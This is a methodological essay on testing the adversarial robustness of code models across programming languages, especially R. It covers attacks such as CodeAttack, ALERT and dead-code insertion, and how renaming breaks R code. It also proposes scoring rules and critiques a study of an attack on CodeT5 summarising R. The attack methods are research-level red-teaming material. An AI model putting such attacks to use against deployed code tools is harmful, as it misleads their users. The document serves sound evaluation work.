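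The hardest part of the attack to replace is the candidate generator's training in the language. CodeBERT was trained on CodeSearchNet, which has no R, so when it fills a gap in an R function, it relies on patterns from Python, Java and the dataset's other languages. If more of its suggestions fail the filters, the search has fewer edits to try, and the victim model will look more robust in R than it is. The model could also look less robust, because names that are strange in R may confuse it more than natural ones do. A tester can check for these effects by counting how many candidates survive the filters in each language and by repeating part of the experiment with a generator trained on R, such as StarCoder.

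### Why ALERT needs more work than CodeAttack

ALERT, the renaming attack described earlier, has stricter rules than CodeAttack, so more of it depends on the language. CodeAttack scores and replaces tokens by position, so a loop variable can end up with two names. ALERT adds up a variable's influence across all its occurrences and renames it in all of them. Yang and colleagues also restrict ALERT to local variables that the code snippet defines, and exclude those that share a name with a field. A new name must not be a keyword or already occur in the snippet.

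To apply these rules, ALERT must identify which names are local variables. Yang and colleagues built a name extractor for C, Python and Java on top of tree-sitter, and they state that their parser cannot handle other languages such as Ruby. Tree-sitter supports many languages through separate grammars, including the R grammar that Zhao and colleagues used. A grammar shows where a name occurs, but the tester still has to write the rules that decide whether it is local and what else refers to it. These rules are hard to write for R because it has no variable declarations and, according to the *Functions* chapter of The R Language Definition, it "can be difficult to determine whether a variable is local or not".

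Attacks that insert code instead of renaming variables have similar problems. In *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) object that hand-written edits take expert effort. Their tool, GraphCodeAttack, searches syntax trees for patterns that tend to go with a particular prediction. A language model fills in the details of a pattern, and the tool inserts the result as dead code, which should not change what the program does. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the approach suits different languages because syntax trees are a generic representation.

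Even if the trees are generic, what counts as dead code depends on the language. An R function returns the value of its last expression, even without a `return` statement. If the tool adds an `if (FALSE)` block at the end of an R function, the block never runs, but the function returns `NULL` instead of its result. The same block could not change a Java method's result in this way, because Java methods use explicit `return` statements to return values.

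Strike, an attack by Duan and colleagues, uses a large language model to insert dead code, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder statements before it renames anything. The attack needs a list of the structures it may rewrite, and the paper gives one list for Java-like languages and another for C-like ones. R would need a third list because it has a `repeat` loop but no `do` loop, and its `switch` is a function, not a control structure.

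### Renaming variables in R

The following constructed example keeps the patients whose score is above a cutoff. It uses `filter` from dplyr, a widely used tidyverse package for working with tables, which R calls data frames.

```r
patients <- data.frame(
  score = c(40, 55, 70, 85),
  age   = c(30, 62, 75, 50)
)

keep_high <- function(patients, cutoff) {
  dplyr::filter(patients, score > cutoff)
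}

keep_high(patients, 60)
```

`score` is a column of the data frame and `cutoff` is an argument of `keep_high`, but they look like the same kind of thing inside `filter`. The table shows what happens when an attack renames one of them inside `keep_high` and changes nothing else.

| Edit inside the function | Result of `keep_high(patients, 60)` |
|---|---|
| None | The patients with scores 70 and 85 |
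| `cutoff` becomes `threshold` | The patients with scores 70 and 85 |
| `score` becomes `rating` | An error, because R finds nothing called `rating` |
| `cutoff` becomes `age` | The patients with scores 40 and 85, and no error |

Renaming `score` to `rating` breaks the code because the column's name is set in the data, which the attack has not changed. When R can't find a column, it looks in the surrounding environment, according to the documentation of rlang, the package behind this behaviour. If the user's workspace contained a variable called `rating`, there might therefore be no error.

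The last row of the table shows the most dangerous case. R looks for `age` among the columns first, so it compares each patient's score with the patient's age instead of 60. The function still returns two patients, so a test that only counted rows would pass. ALERT's rule against reusing names would not help, because `age` does not already occur in the function. Detecting the collision requires the data frame, which a dataset of separate functions does not include.

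A programmer can remove the ambiguity by writing `.data$score > .env$cutoff`, which makes R look for `score` in the data and `cutoff` outside it. tinyheero (2020), in *Use of the .data and .env Pronouns to Disambiguate Your Tidyverse Code*, points out that `.data` alone is not enough. With `.data$score > cutoff`, renaming `cutoff` to `age` would still make R use the `age` column. Most existing code has neither marker, so an attack can't rely on them.

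R's built-in modelling functions cause the same problem as the tidyverse. According to *The R Language Definition*, R evaluates the terms in their formulas using the data first and may then use the caller's variables. Any package can define functions that work this way, so no fixed list of them will be complete. By contrast, in pandas, Python's usual library for tables, programmers normally write a column name as a string, as in `patients["score"]`, which a tool that renames identifiers leaves unchanged.

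Renaming a function's parameter can also break calls that pass the argument by name. Renaming `cutoff` to `threshold` was harmless in the table because the call passed 60 by position. The call `keep_high(patients, cutoff = 60)` would fail because the function no longer has a parameter with that name. Python has named arguments too, but Java does not, so renaming a parameter in Java doesn't affect the method's callers.

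R also accepts shortened argument names. It matches arguments by exact name first, then by the first letters of the name, and finally by position. A call with `cut = 60` sets the argument `cutoff`, so renaming `cutoff` can break the call. Renaming another argument can also break it, if both names then begin with `cut`. This affects scripts more than packages, because R's package checker flags shortened names, according to a reply in the R-help mailing-list thread *no partial matching of argument names after dots argument*.

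In R, a column name that contains a space, such as `blood pressure`, needs backticks around it in code. According to RDocumentation, which hosts R's help pages, backticks also allow reserved words to be used as names. An attack that replaces or deletes one backtick leaves code that does not parse. A renaming tool must also treat `score` as the same name with or without backticks, or it will rename some occurrences and miss others.

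R functions can read the text of their own arguments. The standard `plot` function uses this to label the axes, so `plot(weight)` and `plot(w)` draw the same points with different labels. Renaming `weight` to `w` therefore preserves the program's behaviour only if labels don't count as output, and the tester should decide whether they do before the experiment.

A tool could avoid most of these failures by renaming only local variables that never appear inside a call that looks names up in a data frame. The R dataset that Zhao and colleagues attacked mixes tidyverse and base R code, and this restriction may leave few names to rename in the tidyverse functions. An attack that can change two names will usually do less damage than one that can change eight, even if the model is equally fragile in both languages. Testers should therefore report how many names per function the attack could change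 in each language.

### Whether the edited code has to work

*CodeAttack* does not guarantee working code. The functions in its datasets are fragments that can't be compiled, so three annotators checked the syntax of a sample by eye. They judged 70% of the C# samples, 60% of the Java samples and 76.19% of the Python samples to be syntactically correct. The two older attacks in the comparison, designed for ordinary English text, did worse.

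The samples behind these figures are too small to show that the attack is safer in Python than in Java. Each attack was checked on 60 edited programs, apparently spread over the three languages, since 76.19% matches 16 correct programs out of 21. With about 20 programs per language, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The figures also cover only syntax, so a program that parses but computes something else counts as correct.

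The argument for accepting such edits starts from the idea that computers execute code, while people read it and rely on names and comments to understand it. *CodeAttack* calls this human-readable side of code the "natural channel" and argues that code models work mainly there, because they treat code much like ordinary text and don't run it. On this view, a small slip that a human reader would overlook should not ruin a model's summary, even if the code no longer compiles. This kind of robustness has practical value because programmers do paste unfinished and broken code into assistants.

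*CodeAttack* offers some evidence that people can still understand code after the attack has edited it. Annotators rated the edited Java and C# code 4.14 out of 5 on average for how well they could understand it. They also classified 72.1% of a mixture of original and edited samples as original. This second figure overstates how often edited code passed as original, because the mixture included real originals. If half the samples were originals and the annotators recognised all of them, only about 44% of the edited samples passed as original.

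The argument for requiring unchanged behaviour is that an edit that changes what the code does may also change the correct answer. For example, changing `<` to `<=` in an array-length check may create a security flaw, in which case a detector that reports a flaw is right. The same problem affects code translation. In one of CodeAttack's examples, the edit changes the C# parameter type `byte` to `bytes`, which is not a built-in type, and the CodeBLEU score of the Java translation falls by 20 points. A translator that copied the unknown type would also lose points against the original reference translation, so part of the drop may come from the scoring.

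Real attackers usually need working code too. Someone who wants to slip a flaw into a Julia package can't submit a file that fails to load. *CodeAttack* notes that a model could avoid its adversarial examples by first compiling or running the code. Yang and colleagues ask that an edit preserve the code's behaviour and look natural. They cite a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken coding conventions, so an edit that works but looks odd may still be rejected.

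The case for requiring edits to preserve a program's behaviour is stronger when comparing languages, because the share of edits that break the code can differ from one language to another. A fall in the score then reflects both the model's fragility and damage to the test. The main result should therefore come from semantics-preserving edits. A tester who also cares about typing slips can run a CodeAttack-style test and report it separately.

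### Checking the edits in each language

The tester should check every edit before counting it as a success, starting with the cheapest check.

The first check is whether the edited code parses. The language's own parser is the safest choice. R's `parse` function, for example, checks the syntax of a whole file without running it. Tree-sitter is convenient for handling several languages, but it returns a tree even for code with syntax errors, so the tester has to look for the errors marked in the tree. Parsing is weak evidence that R code will run. *The R Language Definition* gives the example `2 + 2 <- 5`, which the parser accepts but R refuses to run.

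For renaming, the tester can add automatic checks. Duan and colleagues check that a rename covers every occurrence within the variable's scope and that the new name doesn't clash with an existing one. In their tests, 99.58% of renames passed. Of the rewritten loops and conditions, 92.64% passed, 1.83% failed, and the tool's result was inconclusive for the remaining 5.53%. Their datasets were in C and Java, so the figures don't cover clashes between new variable names and data frame columns. An R version of the check should also compare each new name with the column names of any data frame that comes with the code.

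Next, the tester compiles or loads the code. This step catches far more errors in Java than in R. A Java compiler rejects an undeclared variable or an unknown type. R loads `keep_high` without an error after `score` has become `rating`, because it doesn't look the name up until someone calls the function. Python does the same. So a low rejection rate at this step is weaker evidence that the code is valid in R and Python than in Java.

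Running tests is the best check on behaviour. Duan and colleagues did this for their C vulnerability data, which they say comes from Juliet, a suite of small test programs with known flaws. They first ran each original program three times and dropped those without a stable result. Then they put each edited function back into its source file, compiled it and ran it. An edited program with a flaw had to fail in the same way as the original, and a sound one had to produce the same output. They could test about 88% of the cases, and between 98.39% and 98.78% of the edited programs in those cases behaved like the original. Counting only attacks that passed this check lowered the success rate against CodeBERT from 98.82% to 97.57%.

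The origin of these figures needs checking, however. The training and test set sizes and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% are identical to those Yang and colleagues reported for functions from two other C projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. The dataset may be mislabelled in places in one of the papers, or the match may be a copying error. The method is still a good one to follow.

For R, the closest equivalent is to put an edited function back into its package and run the package's own tests. Henry (2020) points out in *Interactivity and programming in the tidyverse* that the same code often runs on different data frames, which may not have the same columns. Renaming `cutoff` to `age` would pass any test whose data frame had no `age` column, but could change the result on a data frame that had one. Functions without tests, or from packages that no longer install, should go into a separate "not checked"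 group. If that group is much larger in R than in Java, the two validity rates describe different kinds of code.

After the automatic checks, people who know the language should read a random sample of the edits and judge whether each one leaves the task's correct answer unchanged and whether the code looks like something a programmer would write. The sample should be the same size in every language and larger than CodeAttack's. With 100 edits per language, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

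The tester then reports, for each language, the share of edits that each check rejected and the share that could not be checked. Readers need these rates to interpret the attack success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 functions in both Java and R, and the checks then reject 5 of the Java successes and 20 of the R ones. The confirmed rates are 45% and 30%, so the model seems more robust in R. But the search stopped at the first edit that fooled the model. In the 20 rejected R cases, it never tried the remaining candidates, and some of those might have been valid and fooled the model too. The true rate could be from 30% to 50% for R and from 45% to 50% for Java, so the experiment does not show in which language the model is more robust. Running the checks inside the search, so that it continues after an invalid edit, removes this uncertainty. Parsing is fast enough to do for every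 candidate, and the tester can run the slower tests only on edits that fool the model.

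## Scoring robustness so that languages can be compared

An attack on several languages produces, for each language, a list of problems or functions with the model's result before and after the edit. Different ways of turning these lists into scores can rank the same two languages in opposite orders. A score's name doesn't reliably identify how it was calculated, because naming is inconsistent across papers. Asgari and colleagues found over 60 metric labels in the 45 papers they reviewed, including several for attack success rate alone.

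### Absolute drop, relative drop and attack success rate

The absolute drop is the score before the attack minus the score after it, in points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the score before the attack. *CodeCrash* (2025), a benchmark of code reasoning, reports both but subtracts the score before the attack from the score after it, so its losses are negative.

Suppose an attack lowers a model's scores in two languages as follows.

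| Language | Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 50% |

A model can lose more points in one language but a larger share of its score in another. This happened in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025), which edited the syntax of partly written functions for models to complete. CodeGen-2B's score fell from 56% to 32% in Java, a drop of 24 points or 43% of its score, and from 13% to 5% in C++, a drop of 8 points or 62%.

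The relative drop is the better main figure for comparing robustness, because B had only 20 points to lose. A team that wants to know how many more of its tasks will fail still needs the absolute drop. Using the percentage increase in failures would reverse the order again, since A's failures rise by 38% (from 40 to 55 per 100 problems) and B's by 13% (from 80 to 90). A paper that gives a percentage change therefore has to state what it is a percentage of.

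When a model solves nearly every problem in both languages, the absolute and relative drops are almost equal. Such models can still lose accuracy, as *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) found for GPT-5-Codex and other strong models on HumanEval prompts with added noise.

Attack success rate is close to the relative drop but can differ from it. Let a be the number of problems the model solved before the edit, b the number of those it fails after the edit, and c the number it solves only after the edit.

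attack success rate = b / a

relative drop = (b − c) / a

If the tester edits only the problems that the model solved at first, no failure can become a success, so the relative drop equals the attack success rate. If the tester edits every problem, some failures become successes and shrink the relative drop. The effect is larger in the weaker language, where the model has more failures to recover. For example, suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems in language A and 20 of 100 in language B, and the edits make it fail half of the problems it had solved and solve 5% of those it had failed. In A, it loses 30 problems and gains 2, a relative drop of 47%. In B, it loses 10 and gains 4, a relative drop of 30%. The attack success rate is 50% in both. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests models on paraphrased questions, reports the two directions of change separately, and a comparison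 of languages should do the same.

Attack success rate can also mislead, because the problems a model solves in B are probably the easiest ones. The rate for B then describes easier problems than the rate for A. If the same problems are translated into both languages, the tester can add a second rate that covers only the problems the model solves in both.

### Robust pass, robust drop and robust relative

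Many studies of code generation use three measures from *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a Python benchmark that applies about 30 types of edit to HumanEval and MBPP prompts. A script randomly edits the task description, the function name, or the syntax or layout of partly written code.

For each problem and each type of edit, the script makes s variants of the prompt, usually five. The model gets credit for the problem only if it solves all of them. This is what "worst of s variants" means: a single failure decides the result. If the model answers each prompt once and there are N problems, the measures are:

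robust pass = (problems solved on all s variants) / N

robust drop = (pass@1 − robust pass) / pass@1

robust relative = (L + G) / N

Here pass@1 is the score on the original prompts. L is the number of problems the model solved on the original prompt but failed on at least one variant. G is the number of problems it failed on the original prompt but solved on at least one variant.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 original problems. It solves 28 of those 40 on all five variants, and 9 of the other 60 on at least one variant but not all five. Its robust pass is 28%, its robust drop is 12/40, or 30%, and its robust relative is (12 + 9)/100, or 21%.

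When the model gives n answers to each prompt, Wang and colleagues group them into n rounds, each with one answer per variant. If r is the number of rounds in which every variant was solved, then

robust pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds from n. The formula gives the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen rounds is fully correct.

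The names are confusing because robust drop is a relative drop, while robust relative is the share of all problems whose result changes in either direction. Robust relative makes weak models look stable because they have few correct answers to lose. With edited descriptions on HumanEval, an older model called GPT-J had a robust relative of 11%, compared with 35% for the largest single-language CodeGen. But GPT-J had solved only 20 of the 164 original problems, while CodeGen had solved 50. GPT-J lost a larger share of its correct answers, with a robust drop of 70% compared with 58% for CodeGen. Robust relative can make a language with a low starting score look stable for the same reason. Wang and colleagues advise reporting all three measures.

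Scores from different values of s are not comparable, because each extra variant gives the model another chance to fail. *CodeFort* (2024), a study of robust training, uses ten variants, while ReCode uses five. ReCode's summary scores are even stricter, because a model counts as robust to edited descriptions only if it solves all five variants for each of ten types of edit, or 50 prompts. If one type of edit has no equivalent in R and the tester drops it, the R test is easier than the Java test.

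### Separating the edit from ordinary variation

A model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time, given the same prompt. For *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each HumanEval prompt to ChatGPT five times. On 39.63% of the problems, at least one answer passed every test and at least one passed none. Only 21.1% of the 76 code-generation papers they reviewed took such variation into account.

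Worst-of-s scoring magnifies this variation. Suppose each variant of a solved problem fails 5% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the edit and independently of the other variants. With five variants, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

| Chance that one variant fails | Counted as failures with s = 5 | With s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 56% | 80% |

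If the model has a failure rate of 15% in R and 5% in Java, the tester would report robust drops of 56% in R and 23% in Java for edits that had no effect. In practice a model tends to fail several variants of the same problem together, which lowers these figures. If the variants always passed or failed together, the drops would be 15% and 5%.

Rabbi and colleagues also scored their results by a milder rule that requires the model to solve three of the five variants. In the example above, that rule would cut the false failures from 23% to about 0.1%. In their data, with edited descriptions, it reduced Qwen2.5-Coder's robust drop from 52% to 14% in Java and from 34% to 7% in C++. Some of the difference may be random variation. The paper describes greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, but it also lists a temperature of 0.2, which allows some randomness.

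To control for variation between runs, the tester reruns the unedited prompt as many times as there are edited variants and scores the reruns by the same rule. If the reruns lose 23% of the solved problems and the edited variants lose 30%, the edits account for only about 7 percentage points of the loss. The tester needs this control in every language because the variation may differ between languages.

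The control is still needed when the temperature is set to zero. Ouyang and colleagues found that, even at that setting, ChatGPT's five answers had no test output in common on 18.29% of HumanEval problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score. He recommends averaging over repeated answers instead.

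The correctness of recent models' code may vary less between runs. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero, and all of them were correct. But a task that a model solves every time is weak evidence of how much correctness would vary on harder tasks, and in a low-resource language more tasks may be near the limit of what the model can do.

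A claim that a model is especially sensitive to one kind of edit needs a second control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the result was not evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender. For code, a tester who thinks misleading names are especially harmful in R should compare them with neutral names that change about as many tokens. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) also supports this control, because it found that different types of perturbation had largely equivalent effects.

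### How many solved problems a comparison needs

With a 20% pass rate on HumanEval's 164 problems, language B has only about 33 solved problems to attack. If the attack succeeds on half of them, the 95% margin of error on its success rate is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 33) ≈ 0.17

or 17 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%. In language A, with 98 solved problems and a 25% loss, the margin is about 9 points. If the two samples were independent, the difference between the languages would be 25 points with a margin of 19. That is enough to conclude that B is more fragile, but not by how much.

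Halving the margin of error takes four times as many solved problems. The three translated task sets that Giagnorio and colleagues prepared have 736 problems in total. A 20% pass rate across them would leave 147 solved problems and a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

In the study by Rabbi and colleagues, InCoder-1B solved 2% of the Java problems, or about three, so its reported robust drop of 88% under edited descriptions is weak evidence of how robust the model is.

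The formula above is also unreliable when the numbers are very small. If an attack succeeds on all three solved problems, the formula gives 100% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 44% to 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples.

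Translated problems are not independent, because a hard problem tends to be hard in every language. Treating 164 problems in five languages as 820 separate items would make a pooled score look more precise than it is. Miller found that allowing for this grouping nearly doubled the standard error on a maths benchmark with each question in many languages. The five variants of one prompt also form a group.

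This dependence helps when comparing languages. If the same problems are hard in both, comparing the results problem by problem removes much of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that when two models each solve about half of the HumanEval problems, an ordinary comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain for two languages will depend on how closely their results correlate across problems.

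The bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between two relative drops. The tester draws 164 problems at random from the 164, allowing repeats and keeping all the language versions and variants of each problem together, then recalculates both drops and their difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the differences. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for small samples, so with only 33 solved problems the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the interval suggests. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has tools for such paired and grouped comparisons.

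### Why a low BLEU score can hide a loss

Most studies of code summarisation have no tests to run, so they use BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. BLEU takes the share of the generated summary's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root and lowers the result if the generated summary is shorter than the reference. Scores run from 0 to 100.

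A wrong summary can still score well above zero. Suppose the reference is "returns the mean of a vector" and the model writes "returns the name of a file". Four of its six words match, and so do two of its five word pairs, but none of the longer sequences do. Without an adjustment the score would be zero. Many versions of BLEU apply smoothing to avoid this. One common version adds 1 to the top and bottom of each share except the first, which gives

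(4/6 × 3/6 × 1/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.36

or 36 points for a summary that is entirely wrong. This short example exaggerates the effect, but code comments do share many stock phrases. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) lists "delegates to the" and "factory method for" among the frequent ones. It also drew 10,000 random pairs of functions from each of several collections. In one collection, about 96% of the pairs overlapped at least slightly in both code and comment.

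The average score for unrelated summaries therefore acts as a floor. Suppose it is 8 points in both languages.

| Language | Before | After | Relative drop | Share of the score above the floor that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 30% | 50% |
| B | 12 | 10 | 17% | 50% |

The attack removed half of the useful overlap in both languages, but B looks almost twice as robust because more of its starting score came from stock phrases. The tester can estimate the score due to stock phrases (the floor) by scoring each summary against the reference for a different, randomly chosen function in the same language. The adjusted loss is (before − after) / (before − floor). If the starting score is barely above the floor, even this figure is unreliable, and the best conclusion is that the model summarises too poorly in that language for a robustness test. The attack on R by Zhao and colleagues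 uses BLEU, so the relative drops they report for R, PHP, Python and Java need this check.

The floor also affects attack success rate when success is defined as a fixed drop in BLEU, as it is for CodeAttack. A summary that starts 3 points above the floor is unlikely to drop by 5, however badly the edit misleads the model.

The version of BLEU also has to be the same in every language. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) lists smoothed and unsmoothed versions in published work. The way text is split into words affects the score too. In an example from *Code to Comment "Translation"*, treating the brackets in `foo()` as separate words moved the score by more than 15 points under one version of BLEU and by nearly 40 under another.

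### Test suites of unequal strength

Tests avoid the problem of word overlap, but a weak test suite lets wrong programs pass. Suppose a model's true score on 100 problems falls from 50% to 35% in each of two languages. If the tests in the first language catch every wrong program, the measured relative drop is 30%. If the tests in the second catch only 60% of wrong programs, 20 of the 50 wrong programs initially pass, so the measured score starts at 70% and falls to 61%. The relative drop is then only 13%, although the model is equally fragile in both languages.

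Translating a benchmark can make its test suite weaker in the new language, because some tests have no equivalent there. For example, a Python test that uses a list of mixed types won't compile in Java. Rabbi and colleagues reduced this difference by using extended suites that average more than 700 tests per problem in each of three languages. A tester can check a suite's strength by putting the same faults, such as `<` in place of `<=`, into the reference solutions in every language and counting how many the tests catch.

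### What to report for each language

A harmful edit may exist even if an attack fails to find one. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) defines robustness as performance under the worst allowed edit, so a stronger attack gives a closer estimate of it. The paper's attack lowered model performance by an average of 87.2% and needed an average of 192 model calls per success, compared with 75.5% and 457 calls for the older MHM attack. A limit of 200 calls would therefore cut MHM off early on many inputs. The limit should be the same in every language, although a language with longer functions may need more calls for an equally thorough search.

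The results for each language should include:

| Figure | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Starting score | The number of problems solved as well as the percentage |
| Absolute and relative drop | The formula, the value of s, and the floor if the score is BLEU |
| Attack success rate | The rate on initially correct items, with the number of items, and what counts as success |
| Reruns of unedited prompts | The loss under the same scoring rule |
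| Edit size | The average number of tokens and names changed |
| Queries | The limit per item and the average number used |
| Validity rate | The share of edits that passed each check, and the share that could not be checked |
| Confidence intervals | The interval for each language and for the difference between languages |

Asgari and colleagues also recommend publishing the model's raw outputs, which would let readers calculate other measures without repeating the attack.

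## An attack on a model that summarises R code

The R study by Zhao and colleagues is the most direct test so far of robustness in a language with little training data. They trained a code model to summarise R functions, attacked it with CodeAttack, and compared the drop in its score with figures for PHP, Python and Java. The drop was proportionally smallest in R, which could mean that the model is more robust in R, but several details of the study make that doubtful. The study is also small, and Zhao and colleagues call it preliminary. They presented it as an eight-minute talk in the early-research track of ICPC 2024, a conference on program comprehension.

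### The model and the R functions

The attack targeted CodeT5. Esmaeili, Saberi and Fard (2024), in *Empirical Studies of Parameter Efficient Methods for Large Language Models of Code*, confirm from its public training data that it was not trained on R before fine-tuning. The function descriptions in the fine-tuning data came from Roxygen, a documentation system for R packages.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model with two batch sizes (the number of examples it processes between updates). They attacked the version that scored 17.73 BLEU on R rather than the one that scored 15.96. When they retrained CodeT5 on the six CodeSearchNet languages, its average BLEU score was 19.47, close to the published 19.55, so their training procedure seems sound.

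Zhao and colleagues describe the R data as 32,671 functions from 1,664 repositories, but the later paper by Zhao and Fard shows that these numbers come from different stages of the work. 1,664 is the number of repositories collected before filtering, while the 32,671 functions are the training part of the final set, which has another 4,084 functions for testing. Zhao and colleagues do not state how many functions they attacked, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the results.

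### How far the scores fell

The table gives the BLEU scores before and after the attack. The drops are calculated from the scores.

| Language | Threshold | Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50 | 16.97 | 11.88 | 5.09 | 30% |
| R | 60 | 16.97 | 12.19 | 4.78 | 28% |
| R | 75 | 16.97 | 12.71 | 4.26 | 25% |
| PHP | Not reported | 20.06 | 11.06 | 9.00 | 45% |
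| Python | Not reported | 20.36 | 7.97 | 12.39 | 61% |
| Java | Not reported | 19.77 | 11.21 | 8.56 | 43% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks still work on a language that the model did not see in pre-training. The results for R support this, since the score fell by at least a quarter at every threshold. However, the study had no control with random edits, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the attack's search for edits.

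The fall in BLEU also doesn't measure how much worse the summaries became for a reader, because rewording an accurate summary can lower its score too. In R, BLEU doesn't even reliably show which model is better. Zhao and Fard asked two graduate students who knew R to rate summaries of 100 functions on how well they covered the key points of the code. CodeT5 averaged 3.53 out of 5 and UniXcoder 3.09, although UniXcoder had the higher BLEU score on the full test set (18.43 to 15.42). The programmers' own descriptions averaged 3.99, so CodeT5's summaries were good enough for an attack to make them noticeably worse. To find out whether the attack did so, people would need to rate the summaries from before and after it.

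### Where the comparison figures come from

Zhao and colleagues describe the PHP, Python and Java results as reproduced, but every score and drop they give for these languages matches a value in *CodeAttack* to two decimal places. *CodeAttack* reports the PHP results in its main text and the Python and Java results in an appendix.

The same error appears in both papers. They give the PHP drop as 9.59, but 20.06 minus 11.06 is 9.00. In *CodeAttack*, the PHP drops for two other attacks on the same model are also about 0.6 too large, so the starting score is probably a misprint for about 20.65. Correcting it would change the relative drop only from 45% to 46%. Zhao and colleagues almost certainly copied these rows, because a new run would be very unlikely to produce the same misprint, and a team that had run the attack on PHP would know which threshold it had used.

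The table therefore combines two experiments by different teams. For PHP, Python and Java, the attacked model was a public version of CodeT5 that others had already fine-tuned for summarisation. For R, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model themselves and had to guess the attack's settings.

### Whether the model is more robust in R

Zhao and colleagues note the smaller drop, suggest that the threshold or the dataset might explain it, and leave the question to later research.

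The threshold could explain much of the gap. It probably concerns how closely the new summary matches the model's original one. It can't be a limit on the BLEU score against the programmer's description, because that score averaged only 17 before the attack and the thresholds were 50 to 75. If the threshold does concern the original summary, lowering it would force the search to do more damage before stopping. This fits the R results, where lowering it from 75 to 50 added 0.83 points to the drop. If the drop kept growing at that rate, it would reach just under 7 points, or 40%, at a threshold of zero, which is close to the figures for Java and PHP but well below Python's 61%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three thresholds.

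The starting scores are another source of doubt. The R model scored 17.73 after fine-tuning but 16.97 at the start of the attack, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have attacked only some of the test functions. Using 17.73 as the starting score would raise R's relative drop to between 28% and 33%, still smaller than the drops for the other languages.

The starting scores in *CodeAttack* are harder to reconcile with other work. *CodeAttack* gives CodeT5 a score of 20.06 in PHP, but Zhao and Fard measured 26.13. For CodeBERT in Python, *CodeAttack* has the higher score, 26.17 compared with their 18.29. The teams may have used different test functions or versions of BLEU, and either difference would make a comparison with R less reliable.

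*CodeAttack* also tested two other models, and their results are the best reason not to attribute the gap to the languages themselves. The table shows the relative drops calculated from the paper's scores, along with the R result.

| Victim model | PHP | Python | Java | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 45% | 61% | 43% | 25–30% |
| CodeBERT | 45% | 29% | 17% | – |
| RoBERTa | 42% | 44% | 29% | – |

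The drop in Java ranges from 17% to 43% depending on the model, and R's drop falls inside that range. The order of the languages also depends on the model, since Python had the largest drop with CodeT5 and PHP with CodeBERT. If Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned CodeBERT instead, R might have looked more fragile than Java.

RoBERTa was pre-trained on ordinary text, not code, so Java was about as new to it in fine-tuning as R was to CodeT5. CodeBERT has the same basic design but was also pre-trained on code, and its performance fell less under attack in both Python and Java. This suggests that a model is more fragile in a language it has not seen in pre-training, the opposite of what the R result seems to show. The evidence is weak, though, because CodeBERT also generated the candidate replacements. Replacements to which CodeBERT assigns a high probability may reduce its performance less than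 they reduce that of other models.

The R data may also have made the attack harder. When Zhao and Fard tested CodeT5, it scored 18.36 on functions from projects in its training data and only 5.9 on functions from other projects. The attacked model started at 16.97, so most of its test functions probably came from projects in its training data. Functions in one package often have similar descriptions, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some functions in their data have identical ones. Even after an attack had changed a name, a model might identify the package from other clues in the code and produce one of that package's common descriptions. It would then appear robust only on packages from its training data. Testing on other packages would avoid this problem, but a starting score of 5.9 may be too close to the BLEU floor to show much of a drop.

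A weak candidate generator could also have reduced the damage in R. None of these explanations is proven, but together they mean that the gap doesn't show whether the model is more or less robust in R than in Java.

The easiest way to find out would be to do the missing runs. Zhao and colleagues published their scripts, so another team could attack CodeT5 in Java, Python and PHP at thresholds of 50, 60 and 75. Fine-tuning the Java model on 32,671 functions, the same number as for R, would also remove the difference in labelled data.

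### Which tokens the attack exploited

Zhao and colleagues also wanted to know which parts of R code were most vulnerable. For each type of token, such as identifiers or strings, let n be the number of times it occurs in the data, a the number of times CodeAttack attacked it, and s the number of those attacks that succeeded. Their two measures are:

normalised success rate = s / n

importance = (s / n) / a

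They report that identifiers were the most important type, followed by the backtick, the equals sign, a type called `default_argument`, and the closing bracket.

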